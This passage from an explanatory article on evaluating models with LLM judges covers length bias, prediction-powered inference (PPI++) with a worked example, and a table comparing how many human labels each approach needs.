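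Collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't remove the need for human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* finds that when a judge compares answers, the comparisons alone can't show whether a model wins because its answers are better or because the judge favors a feature such as length. If length is the suspected cause, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then averaging the results.

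### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++:

estimate = human win rate in the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 random pairs and A wins 59% of them. The judge gives A 65% of the same pairs but 67.2% of all pairs, which suggests that the sample was slightly unfavourable to A. With λ = 0.64, the estimate is 59% + 0.64 × 2.2 points, or 60.4%.

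The method chooses λ to reduce the estimate's variance. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to human preferences, λ would be near zero and the estimate close to the plain human average. A poor judge therefore does less harm here than in the correction formula, where a low J magnifies every error. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable as judge quality fell, while the shared correction did not.

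PPI++ requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the pairs being judged. If A's true win rate is different in the labelled sample, the PPI++ estimate is biased, but the Rogan–Gladen correction is not. PPI++ also generally requires separate labels for each model.

### Choosing by purpose and labelling cost

The right approach depends on whether the user needs verdicts on single items or only an average. A corrected average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to publish a particular answer. That person needs a threshold and human follow-up. A developer who only wants to know which model is better has little reason to skip pairs.

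The table compares how many human labels are needed for a million pairs. It assumes a judge with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.70, a true win rate of 62%, and 60% coverage where the judge skips. In the last four rows, the target is a 95% margin of error of 5 points.

| Approach | What the user gets | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, and people label every skipped pair | A label for every pair | Calibration set, plus 400,000 |
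| Threshold, and people label a sample of skipped pairs | A win rate, with accepted errors left uncorrected | Calibration set, plus about 60 |
| Human labels on a random sample, no judge | A win rate | About 360 |
| Correction from error rates | A win rate | About 550, reusable if error rates stay the same |
| PPI++ | A win rate | About 220 for each model |

For this judge, the correction needs more labels than an evaluation without a judge, so it is worth using only if the user can safely share the labels between models. PPI++ needs about 40% fewer labels than human evaluation alone, a modest reduction given that it requires running a judge on a million pairs. A better judge would reduce the number of labels further.

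Choosing which items people label may reduce the cost further. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, tested seven ways of choosing them and estimated the agreement between human and judge ratings up to 41% more precisely than with random sampling. But PPI++ in the form above needs a random sample, so a user who deliberately labels more of the difficult pairs has to weight the labeled pairs to correct for this.

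A user can set the threshold and estimate the win rate with the same labels. If the 500 labelled pairs that Jung and colleagues used to set a threshold were a random sample of the pairs to be judged, they would also give a PPI++ estimate of the win rate with a margin of about 3 points for this judge. The user could then use the threshold to accept or skip individual verdicts, and calculate the win rate from all the verdicts, including the skipped ones.
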